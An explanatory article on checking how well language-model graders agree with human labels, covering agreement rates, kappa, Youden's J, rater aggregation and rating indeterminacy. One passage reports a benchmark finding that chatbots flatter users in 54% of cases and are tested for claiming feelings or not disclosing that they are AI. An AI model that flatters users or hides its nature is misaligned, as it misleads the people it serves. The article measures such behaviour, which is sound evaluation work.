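# Reporting and monitoring how well model graders agree with human labels

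## Model graders and why they are checked against people

A model grader, which many authors call a "judge" or "autograder", is a language model that scores the output of an AI system. Researchers use one when an evaluation asks for open-ended text, such as a summary, medical advice or a reply to a dangerous request, and no simple program can tell a good output from a bad one. People can do this scoring, but reading thousands of outputs takes a lot of time and money. *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives that cost and the growing volume of evaluations as the reasons for the move to model graders.

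Graders make mistakes, some of them systematic. The same post mentions studies in which graders gave higher marks to outputs from their own model family, to longer outputs, or to outputs in a particular style. These errors carry over into evaluation scores, so researchers ask people to label some of the same outputs and count how often the grader's verdict matches the human one. The human verdict on an item is its reference label, and the items that both people and the grader have scored make up the human-labelled set.

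### How a model-graded evaluation runs

Suppose an evaluation measures how often a chatbot gives harmful replies. The evaluator runs the chatbot on a task (here, a user's prompt) and keeps the output. The evaluator then uses a template to combine the prompt, the output and a rubric (the written criterion for the verdict) into one request to the grader.

UK AISI's *Model Grading* documents this step for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. The grader's default instructions are to reason first and end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Inspect uses a text-matching rule to find the last such grade in the reply, converts C to 1 and I to 0, and averages the results. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the grader marked 80% of the scored outputs correct, which may differ from the share that are actually correct.

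An average score can leave out items that have no usable grade. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct, one incorrect, one on which the scoring code fails, and one where the matching rule finds no grade in the grader's reply. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two. Excluding the others is harmless if grades are missing at random, but if a grader tends to refuse to discuss the most dangerous outputs, the average will mostly reflect the milder ones.

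### The parts of the grader

The institute's scoring policy treats the grader as a measurement instrument. The grader consists of a particular model version, a prompt with its rubric, generation settings, and the code that reads the verdict. Changing any of these can change the verdict on the same output.

An example grader configuration from OpenAI names a dated model version and has separate fields for the prompt, sampling settings, score range and pass threshold. Under the prompt, an answer scores 1 if it matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if its meaning is somewhat similar, and 0 otherwise. With the same model and prompt, answers that score 0.5 would pass at a threshold of 0.4 and fail at 0.6.

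A model grader's verdict can change when its instructions are reworded, even if their meaning stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave twenty-five graders 880 human-labelled items under two equivalent instructions. On all four tasks, the graders' verdicts matched less often across the two wordings than across repeats of an identical prompt. In a much smaller test, with ten questions and two graders, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an equivalent rewording reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. It concludes that "the judge" is the combination of model and prompt.

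Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words, had a smaller effect than wording in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for graders of software tool calls. Varying it between 0.3 and 1.0 shifted one grader's alignment by at most 0.6 percentage points over 3,771 records, while minor wording changes could shift alignment by 1 to 5 points. Individual verdicts can still flip in both directions when the average barely changes, and UK AISI warns that Inspect's default settings can change the grades of borderline answers from run to run.

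A team that only upgrades its evaluation software may also change its grader. Recent versions of Inspect use default grading prompts about 150 tokens longer than earlier ones, and they put a new random code in every request so that an output cannot include fake copies of the markers around it. As a result, rescoring an old log may not reproduce the old grades exactly. When several models vote as a panel, Inspect now requires more than half of them to return the same grade, whereas it used to accept the most common grade. If the team doesn't specify a grading model, Inspect uses the model under evaluation, which then grades its own outputs.

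### An example with 200 responses

People label 200 of the chatbot's responses, 40 as harmful and 160 as harmless. Using the same rubric, the grader flags 30 of the harmful responses and 8 of the harmless ones.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: harmful** | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| **Grader: harmless** | 10 | 152 | 162 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The agreement rate is the share of labelled items on which the grader's verdict matches the reference label. Here they match on 30 harmful and 152 harmless responses, so the rate is 182 of 200, or 91%.

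A positive label means that an item has the property the evaluation tests for, in this case harm. Sensitivity is the share of items people labeled positive that the grader also marks positive. The grader marks 30 of the 40 harmful responses as harmful, so its sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of items people labeled negative that the grader also marks negative. The grader marks 152 of the 160 harmless responses as harmless, so its specificity is 95%.

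The base rate is the true share of positive items in a set. If one takes the human labels as the truth, it is 40 of 200, or 20%. The base rate ties the other figures together, because the agreement rate is an average of sensitivity and specificity that weights each by how common its items are:

0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.91

Harmless responses make up four fifths of the weight in the 91% figure, and this grader grades them well. A reader who saw only that figure would probably not guess that the grader misses one in four harmful responses.

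### Why agreement does not carry over from one use to another

One reason follows from the formula, because the agreement rate depends on the share of harmful responses and can change even when the grader gets no better or worse. Suppose the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used on a set of deliberately provocative prompts where half the responses are harmful. Its agreement rate drops to 85%. On ordinary traffic, where 2% of responses are harmful, it rises to almost 95%.

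In practice sensitivity and specificity also vary, since some rubrics are harder to apply and some outputs are harder to read. The best-known demonstration is *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), though newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 human-annotated datasets with over 70,000 items, and ran 11 models on it as graders. The datasets cover judgments such as grammar, toxicity, translation quality and the soundness of reasoning steps. The models received the human annotators' original instructions where these were available. The team computed kappa for items with categories and a rank correlation for items with graded scores. Kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

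GPT-4o, the best model on average, reached a kappa of 0.84 on one set of instruction-following judgements. Its kappa was 0.58 on an adversarial version of that set, 0.05 on a set of dialogues and −0.24 on a set of safety ratings. The average over the categorical datasets was 0.28. The smaller Mixtral-8x7B scored higher than GPT-4o on a test of whether sentences are acceptable English, with 0.55 against 0.34.

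Task difficulty explains only part of this spread. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a human ceiling for some datasets by comparing single annotators with the combined human label. On one dialogue dataset the ceiling was 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.24, while on a dataset about the factual consistency of summaries the ceiling was 0.74 and GPT-4o scored 0.72. The safety and toxicity results are harder to interpret because models often refused to answer, and the team replaced invalid answers with random ones, which pulls kappa towards zero. Random answers would not be expected to pull kappa clearly below zero, so the negative values have another cause.

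Agreement with people still varies between datasets, even with stronger models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 human-annotated datasets of text, images, audio and video. The test replaces one of three human annotations per item with the model's and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin, which is less direct than comparing the model with a reference label. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and the outcome depended mainly on the dataset. Every model passed on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, including one with only 3 billion parameters. Every model failed on a dataset about loneliness, where the people agreed with each other very closely (0.90 on a chance-corrected scale) but including the best model lowered the panel's agreement to 0.61. Capability clearly helps, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful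 model, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets when it could use its best prompting method. Both studies include DICES-350, a collection of safety ratings. GPT-4o's kappa on it was negative in the older study, and ten of the eleven text models still lowered the panel's agreement in the newer one.

A grader's results on well-known benchmarks are a poor substitute for measuring its agreement with people on one's own task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders on three benchmarks. MT-Bench records expert preferences between chatbot answers, RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and JudgeBench (unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH) labels answers by objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The researchers switched off the built-in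 reasoning of several models to keep them comparable, which may have affected the scores, but a team that chose its grader from the MT-Bench ranking would have known little about how it would do on the other two.

Agreement also varies within a single field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies that compared graders with medical experts and found agreement rates from 0.66 to 0.96. In one study it covers, the same grader agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%, so the choice of reference label can matter as much as the choice of grader. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a grader is adequate only for a particular purpose, with particular users and circumstances. The 91% in the example applies to one grader, one rubric and one chatbot's responses.

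### What repeatability and agreement between graders leave open

Measuring how well a grader agrees with people requires human labels, which are expensive. Two cheaper checks can't replace them because they only compare model verdicts with each other. The first, self-consistency, tests whether a grader returns the same verdicts when it is run several times on the same items. The second tests whether two different graders return matching verdicts.

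A grader that gives the same labels on every run also makes the same errors on every run. The grader in the example could have a self-consistency of 100% and still miss the same ten harmful responses each time, which is a sensitivity of 75%.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both properties on the same outputs. A small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions three times each, and nine people scored each of the 300 responses from 0 to 100. Two locally run graders, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored every response three times with the same rubric. LLaMA gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but agreed less with people, and on average it scored responses 23 points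 too high. The results again varied by subject. On mathematics, the correlation was 0.026 for LLaMA and 0.506 for Qwen.

The study tested only two small graders on the output of one very weak model, so it provides little evidence of how well current graders agree with people. The human scores were also oddly uniform, with an average correlation of 0.967 between the nine people, whereas the human ceilings for graded scores in JUDGE-BENCH range from 0.56 to 0.81. The study does show that a grader can be almost perfectly repeatable and still agree only weakly with people, and larger tests suggest the same. Norman and colleagues presented pairs of answers in both orders and found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable (0.992) but strongly favoured one position in the pair. Poor repeatability is still worth knowing about, because a grader whose verdicts change from run to run cannot match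 a fixed label every time.

Agreement between graders can also mislead, because models may share errors. Tiwari's two graders correlated with each other at 0.531, more than either did with the people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, reports a similar pattern for three graders that judged how comprehensive a legal analysis was. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.41, but their correlations with the average of three human annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators hardly agreed among themselves (0.09), so weak correlations with their average are partly to be expected, but the graders' agreement with each other still doesn't show that they were accurate.

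The medical study *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives a clearer example of shared errors. Four graders and two clinicians judged whether an AI system had expressed appropriate uncertainty on 50 items. All four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and nearly all their errors were in that direction. GPT-5.5, for example, was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 still differed clearly. Majority voting can cancel independent errors but not a leniency that all the graders share, and in this small sample adding graders did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'. Panels do sometimes help, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found. Ensembles were near the top of its range of results, including a panel of three models that reached 0.90 when compared with human experts on questions about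 lung cancer care.

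## The human labels that serve as the reference

An agreement rate counts every mismatch against the grader, even when the human label is wrong. The rate's reliability therefore depends on who labelled the items, what instructions they followed and how the evaluator combined their labels.

### What makes a label fit to judge a grader by

Raters need to know enough to apply the rubric. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested graders that compare answers with known correct ones, including answers about technical problems and company filings. Its human labels came from graduates with relevant domain knowledge and earlier experience of this kind of scoring. The raters studied worked examples, then did a 350-task pilot, and could continue only if they reached 80% accuracy. This training should reduce careless errors. It also favours people who read the rubric as its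 designers do, so these raters probably agree with each other more than untrained experts would.

Human raters and the model grader should use the same rubric, since otherwise they may disagree only because they answered different questions. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe this problem in studies that used SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries that researchers often use to validate graders. SummEval's raters looked at five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, based on whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One later study asked its grader for a score from 1 to 3 that also covered spelling and word choice. Another included a scale from 1 to 100. A third didn't define fluency and asked for either a score out of 10 or a choice between two summaries.

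Raters should also label independently. If two people discuss an item before they label it, their labels partly repeat one opinion, which inflates human–human agreement. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots answer people differently depending on the gender or social class that their names suggest. Their five raters received the same definitions as the grader and had to keep their scores private until the round closed. The team also replaced names in the chatbots' answers with a placeholder so that the names couldn't influence the scores.

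Hiding the grader's verdict from raters matters for a similar reason. A rater who sees the verdict first may accept it on borderline items, which raises agreement without making the grader any better. In the earlier example of 200 responses, the grader missed 10 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 8 harmless ones. If raters saw the verdicts and accepted 5 of the misses and 4 of the wrong flags, agreement would rise from 91% to 95.5% and apparent sensitivity from 75% to 87%.

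People can still review mismatches after the human labeller and the grader have both recorded their verdicts, and this often turns up real labelling errors. But if they review only mismatches, any label they change turns a mismatch into a match, and items that the labeller and the grader both got wrong stay uncorrected. A fairer review includes some matching items and doesn't show which verdict came from the grader.

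### Turning several labels into one

When several people label each item, evaluators usually combine the answers into a single reference label. With a majority vote, the label is the same whether three raters all agreed or split two to one, so a grader that contradicts it may disagree with all three raters or agree with one of them. The medical grader mentioned earlier, for example, matched at least one expert far more often than it matched the majority.

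A majority vote also sets a cutoff at one half, and evaluators could choose a different one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the cutoff as a policy decision. Its example is Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments whose creators count a comment as toxic at a cutoff of 0.5. If four in ten raters call a comment toxic, it is labeled non-toxic at that cutoff but toxic at 0.3. Lowering the cutoff raises the base rate, and it can change a grader's agreement rate even if no rater or grader changes a verdict.

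Evaluators often average the raters' scores when the labels are graded. An average of 3 on a five-point scale can come from three raters who all chose 3, or from raters who chose 1, 3 and 5. Averages can also be fractions such as 3.67, which a grader restricted to whole numbers cannot match exactly. Evaluators then tend to report a correlation, which ignores whether the grader is too strict or too lenient overall.

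In adjudication, another person settles the raters' disagreements, or the raters settle them together. This works well when a disagreement comes from a slip, such as missing a sentence. When the rubric itself allows two readings, the final label records the adjudicator's reading and looks as certain as a unanimous one. Like the raters, adjudicators must not see the grader's verdict, because they decide the items on which it would influence them most.

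An evaluator who keeps the individual labels can recover all of this information. The evaluator can also skip the combined label and compare the grader with each rater separately.

### Human–human agreement as the comparison

Human–human agreement, which is how often two people agree when they label the same items independently, gives a standard for judging a model grader. A grader that matches human labels on 85% of items is doing well if two people agree on 86% of them, but badly if two people agree on 98%.

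*Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for a benchmark of chatbots' social behaviour. The benchmark measures how often chatbots break any of nine rules, for example by flattering users, claiming to have feelings or failing to disclose that they are AI. Claude Opus 4.6 grades the replies. To check its grades, six people labelled 90 replies, judging whether each one broke a particular rule. A different pair of people labelled each group of 30.

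The team then compared the grader with each person separately, and the two people in each pair with each other. The grader agreed with people in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons (kappa 0.76). Huang and colleagues conclude that the grader is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. That is a reasonable reading, but kappa varied between pairs by much more than the 0.05 gap between these two values. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 across the three human pairs, and from 0.43 to 0.86 between the grader and each of the six people. With 30 replies per pair, a grader somewhat worse than a typical person could easily have produced the same result.

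A follow-up with 180 new replies, 20 for each rule, was less favourable to the grader. The raters used the grader's own rubric text, and the team compared their labels with verdicts stored from the main evaluation and used in the published scores. The grader agreed with people 82.2% of the time (kappa 0.65), and people agreed with each other 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.73).

Agreement also differed a lot between rules. On flattery, two people agreed on 90% of replies, but the grader agreed with people in only 70% of comparisons. For two alternative graders, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 65%. The benchmark found that flattery is one of the rules chatbots break most often, at 54% across 26 models, so the grader is weak on one of the benchmark's main findings. Each rule's human–human figure comes from only 20 replies, so a single changed label moves it by five percentage points,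 but the gap on flattery is 20 points.

*Judge's Verdict* applied the human standard to 54 graders. Three experts scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it addressed the question. Han and colleagues first correlated each grader's scores with the average of the three experts' scores and kept the 36 graders with a correlation of at least 0.80. For each remaining grader, they calculated kappa with each expert separately, then compared the average of the three values with the average kappa between experts, which was 0.801.

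Twenty-seven of the 36 graders passed this second test. GPT-4o was among the nine that failed, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728. The team added the kappa test because correlation is unaffected by consistent strictness or leniency.

The team calls 23 of the successful graders "human-like" because their agreement with the experts was within one standard deviation of the human average. It calls the other four "super-consistent" because their agreement was more than one standard deviation above that average. These labels depend on small differences. The four super-consistent graders have kappas from 0.804 to 0.813, while GPT-4.5 counts as human-like at 0.806. Widening the band to 1.5 standard deviations leaves no graders in the super-consistent group.

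Han and colleagues suggest that the four graders may avoid the slips that individual experts make, or may miss subtleties on which experts reasonably differ. The team says its benchmark can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### How a grader can seem to agree better than people do

A grader can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other simply by giving the majority verdict. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but the majority verdict matches two of the three raters. Suppose the raters are unanimous on 80% of items and split on 20%. Two raters then agree on about 87% of items on average, while a grader that always gives the majority verdict agrees with a rater on about 93%. The grader doesn't have to be more accurate than the majority to do this, and it would produce the same pattern as super-consistency even if the majority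 were wrong.

The effect is stronger when evaluators compare the grader with the average of several raters but compare each person with only one other. Every rater's scores contain some individual noise, such as a moment of inattention or a habit of scoring low, and averaging cancels part of it. The grader therefore has a steadier reference than any person does, which raises its correlation.

In the study by Abeliuk and colleagues, model graders scored the chatbots' advice from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for technicality, meaning how specialised the language was. Three of the five human raters scored each of 198 answers, and the team correlated the grader's scores with the average of the three raters' scores. For technicality, the rank correlation was 0.557, compared with 0.307 between pairs of raters. For helpfulness, it was 0.423, compared with 0.147. The team doesn't claim that its graders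 are better than people and says that averaging probably explains the difference.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much averaging explains. Assume that each score is made up of a part that all raters share and independent noise, with the same amount of noise for everyone. If two raters correlate at r, the average of three raters has a variance of (1 + 2r)/3 times that of a single rater. A fourth rater of the same kind would then correlate with the average at

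r / √((1 + 2r)/3)

The study also reports ordinary linear correlations, which suit this formula better than rank correlations. For technicality, raters correlated with each other at 0.342, so a fourth rater should correlate with the average at about 0.46. The grader correlated with it at 0.569. For helpfulness, raters correlated with each other at 0.148, so a fourth rater should correlate with the average at about 0.23, and the grader did so at 0.431. On these assumptions, averaging accounts for about half of the grader's lead over the raters on technicality and about a quarter on helpfulness.

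The graders may be less noisy than a single person. Their agreement with the human scores may also be higher because the team reported whichever model correlated best with those scores on each dimension. Four of the five raters helped write the study, but the outside rater agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other.

The helpfulness scores have a more basic problem under the same model. If three similar people had rated the answers instead, we would expect their average to correlate with the first panel's at only about 0.34. Because the reference would change so much with another panel, a grader's level of agreement with it can't be clearly established.

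Evaluators can avoid the unequal comparison by leaving out each rater in turn and comparing both that rater and the grader with the average of the remaining raters. The reference is then equally noisy for both.

### Whether the human labels are valid

High agreement between people shows that they apply a rubric consistently, but not that the rubric measures the intended property. If a helpfulness rubric leads people and the model grader to reward long answers, human–human and grader–human agreement can both be high even though the scores mostly reflect length.

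*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* points out that researchers usually defend graders by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. In measurement theory, this correlation is evidence of convergent validity, but it counts only if the human scores are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that they are, and this doubt is the core of their objection. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of generated text, which found inconsistent definitions of the criteria and vague instructions to raters, and interviews in which practitioners were unclear about what expertise raters needed.

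Poor human labels can also make a grader look better than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work by Elangovan and colleagues, who found that correlations between automatic and human scores can look artificially high when the human labels are very uncertain.

The objection applies much more to some human-labelled sets than to others. Raters have less room for misunderstanding when they check an answer against a known correct one than when they score "fluency" without a definition. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper that takes its examples from a review it describes as not exhaustive, so it gives reasons to inspect a set of labels but doesn't estimate how many sets are unsound. Evaluators can respond by defining the property before labelling starts, asking raters to explain some of their verdicts, and checking whether the labels correlate with a measure outside the rubric.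 For helpfulness, that measure could be whether users who followed the advice completed their task.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

An item may have no single correct label, even when the rubric is valid and the raters are careful. Whether a remark is toxic can depend on the cultural setting, and two people may reasonably differ on whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. Guerdan and colleagues call this "rating indeterminacy" in the final version of their paper.

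The usual labelling task makes the problem hard to see because it is a forced choice, in which raters must select exactly one option. Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in the resulting labels. Raters interpret the item differently, they make mistakes, and when they find more than one option reasonable they have to pick one anyway. The paper writes this as

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the shares of raters who, if they answered carefully, would accept only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. E adds their mistakes, F describes how they choose when they accept both, and O is the distribution of forced choices that the evaluator sees.

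F can change the majority label even when raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic", 40% accept both, and nobody makes a mistake. If those who accept both choose "toxic" a quarter of the time, "toxic" gets 40% of all votes and the majority label is "not toxic". If they choose it three quarters of the time, "toxic" gets 60% and becomes the majority label. An evaluator who has only the forced choices can't recover the raters' opinions without knowing how those who accept both labels choose between them.

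This can lead a team to choose the wrong grader. Suppose 40 of 100 comments could defensibly be labelled either way, and the raters always label those 40 "not toxic". One grader is right on all 60 clear comments but labels the other 40 "toxic", so its agreement rate is 60%. Another makes 10 mistakes on the clear comments but labels the other 40 "not toxic", so its agreement rate is 90%. A team comparing agreement rates would choose the second grader, even though all of the first grader's labels are defensible.

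In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. The graders they selected with forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those they selected with their own method. The loss on an ordinary task may be much smaller.

The paper's main remedy is to let raters select every option they consider reasonable. It calls the selected options a response set. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" gives the same information, provided the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise some people will use it to mean that they aren't sure. The evaluator then records the share of raters who accept each option, which in the example above is 70% for "toxic" and 70% for "not toxic". The grader answers in the same format,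 and the evaluator compares the two sets of shares. Mean squared error is one suitable measure, according to a daily.dev summary of the researchers' post on Carnegie Mellon University's machine-learning blog.

Response sets require new labels, since existing evaluations normally collect forced choices. The evaluator must also decide what share of raters must accept "toxic" before a comment counts as toxic. Chehbouni and colleagues give a further reason to keep the full distribution on contested subjects such as hate speech, where disagreement between people can be informative and a single label erases it.

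Teams that have only forced choices can still learn something by separating the items raters agreed on from those they split on. With two raters and a yes-or-no label, this is possible even from published percentages. When the raters give opposite labels, the grader's verdict matches exactly one of them, so each such item adds one match and one mismatch. Subtracting these leaves the grader's record on the items where both raters agreed. The last column below shows the result for the follow-up study by Huang and colleagues, with 20 replies per rule.

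| Rule against | Two people agree | Grader agrees with a person | Grader's matches where both people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing emotions | 85% | 92.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Artificially human speech | 75% | 82.5% | 14 of 15 |
| Deferring to the user | 80% | 70% | 12 of 16 |
| Flattery | 90% | 70% | 13 of 18 |

On artificially human speech, five of the seven mismatches come from replies on which the two raters disagreed, and a better grader could not have avoided them. On flattery, ten of the twelve mismatches come from five replies that both raters labelled the same way. Disagreement between raters therefore explains little of the grader's weakness on flattery, and the team would do better to examine those five replies and the flattery rubric than to collect more opinions on the replies that divided the raters.

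## Agreement rates, kappa and other statistics

Two evaluators can use the same labels and report quite different figures for how well a grader agrees with people. For the 200 chatbot responses in the earlier example, the agreement rate is 0.91, Cohen's kappa is 0.71, and AC1, an alternative to kappa, is 0.87. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and which one to report depends on what the evaluator wants to use the grader for.

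### From the agreement rate to kappa

The agreement rate is the easiest statistic to understand, but it can be high even if the grader ignores what the responses say. People labeled 160 of the 200 responses harmless, so a grader that never flags a response would agree with them 80% of the time. The 91% agreement rate is only 11 percentage points above that.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures agreement above the level expected by chance. "Chance" has a specific meaning here. It is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own overall share of positive labels but their labels were otherwise unrelated. In the example, people marked 20% of the responses harmful and the grader marked 19%. Unrelated labels would both be "harmful" on 0.20 × 0.19 = 3.8% of responses and both be "harmless" on 0.80 × 0.81 = 64.8%, so chance agreement is 0.686. Kappa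 is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

kappa = (0.91 − 0.686) / (1 − 0.686) = 0.71

Readers need the agreement rate or the table of counts to work out how many errors a grader made, because a kappa of 0.71 doesn't mean that the grader is right on 71% of items.

For the grader that never flags anything, chance agreement is 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.80. Its actual agreement is also 0.80, so its kappa is zero. Graders sometimes behave like this. In one validation, the grader called all 105 responses faithful.

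*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when comparing small graders with each other on medical chatbots' answers. On whether an answer suggested a laboratory test or a specialist, Llama and OLMo gave the same verdict for 97.58% of answers, but their kappa was 0.000. Nearly all the verdicts were "no", and the two graders did not agree on which answers deserved a "yes". OLMo and Qwen agreed less often on whether an answer suggested managing the symptoms at home (79.00% of answers), but their kappa was higher, at 0.480.

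### How the base rate changes both figures

Kappa corrects for the higher chance agreement that unbalanced labels produce, but it still depends on the base rate. In the table below, the example grader's sensitivity stays at 75% and its specificity at 95%, and only the share of harmful responses changes.

| Base rate | Agreement rate | Kappa | Agreement rate of a grader that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
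| 1% | 95% | 0.21 | 99% |
| 5% | 94% | 0.53 | 95% |
| 20% | 91% | 0.71 | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 50% |

At a base rate of 5%, the example grader finds three quarters of the harmful responses but has a lower agreement rate than a grader that finds none, so a team choosing by agreement rate would pick the grader that misses them all.

The agreement rate falls as harmful responses become more common, but kappa follows a less obvious path. Write b for the base rate, q for the share of responses that the grader flags, and J for sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.70 for this grader. Rearranging the definition of kappa then gives

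kappa = 2b(1 − b)J / [b(1 − q) + (1 − b)q]

When the grader flags the same share of responses as people do (q = b), kappa equals J. At a base rate of 20%, the grader flags 19% of responses, so kappa is close to 0.70. At 5%, it flags 8.5%, more than half of those flags are wrong, and kappa drops to 0.53. At a base rate of 50%, kappa equals J regardless of how many responses the grader flags.

The agreement rate and kappa therefore depend on the set of items as well as on the grader. A team that validates this grader on a set where half the responses are harmful will find a kappa of 0.70, but it should expect about 0.53 on traffic where 5% are harmful. Two published kappas of 0.53 and 0.70 could therefore come from equally good graders.

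### Sensitivity plus specificity minus one

J, known as Youden's J, is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags minus the share of harmless responses that it flags. In the example, it is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader that flags both kinds equally often scores 0, including one that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the same information on a different scale and is 0.85 in the example.

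*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends these two statistics for choosing a grader when the aim is to compare how often different AI systems do something. Its main argument is that J determines how much of a real difference shows up in the scores. Suppose 10% of one chatbot's responses and 30% of another's are harmful. The example grader would flag 12% of the first chatbot's responses and 26% of the second's. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14, which is 20 times the grader's J of 0.70. The gap shrinks by the same factor at any base rate, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots.

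One of their examples uses 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. A sensitive grader caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the other responses. A more cautious grader caught 57% and correctly passed 92%. The cautious grader has the higher agreement rate (0.90 against 0.85) and the higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from the published counts), but the sensitive grader has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

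Collot and colleagues call the sensitive grader the better one, and they have a good case when the goal is to compare violation rates between systems. A team that sends every flagged response to a human reviewer might prefer the cautious grader, because 41% of the responses it flags are real violations, compared with 32% for the sensitive grader. However, the cautious grader misses 43% of violations, while the sensitive one misses 24%. J gives equal weight to the rates of missed violations and false alarms, which doesn't suit every purpose.

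The team also ran 100,000 simulations that used each statistic to choose among three graders. The best grader was the one that most often put five AI systems in the right order. Using balanced accuracy identified it 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the agreement rate and 61.7% for F1, which ignores correctly passed items. The simulations left out kappa, so they don't show how much worse it would have done. They also drew each grader's error rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so many of the simulated graders were worse than any that people would use.

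They object to kappa itself because they see correcting for chance as irrelevant when the truth is known. Their objection holds for labels such as whether an answer matches a known result. But when the reference label is one person's judgement, an evaluator will often want to compare grader–human agreement with human–human agreement. Kappa suits this comparison if both kappas are calculated on the same items. It treats both raters alike, whereas sensitivity and specificity require one rater's labels to count as the truth.

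### The dispute over kappa with rare categories

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether kappa misleads when one category is rare. Two papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990 made the problem well known. *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement* (Gwet, 2002) illustrates it with two sets of 100 items. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses the same counts to compare several alternatives to kappa.

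| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose category 1 | 40 | 80 |
| Both raters choose category 2 | 45 | 5 |
| The raters differ | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B-statistic | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The raters agree on 85 items in each set, yet kappa is less than half as high on the skewed one. Gwet finds such a low value hard to justify and attributes it to how kappa calculates chance agreement, which comes to 0.78 for the skewed set. In his view, raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses. A guess between two categories matches the other rater half the time, so chance agreement should never exceed 0.5.

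*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* raises a related objection. If most items are in category 1, two experts will both choose it often because they recognise it. Kappa estimates chance agreement only from how often they choose each category, so it can't separate agreement due to expertise from agreement due to chance.

Kappa can also be higher when raters differ more in how often they say "yes", even if their agreement rate is the same. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two cases in which raters agree on 60% of items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says "yes" to 60% of items and the other to 70%, but 0.26 when the shares are 60% and 30%. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that this pattern holds generally when the agreement rate is fixed. A grader that flags far too many responses can therefore have a higher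 kappa than one that flags about the right number, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

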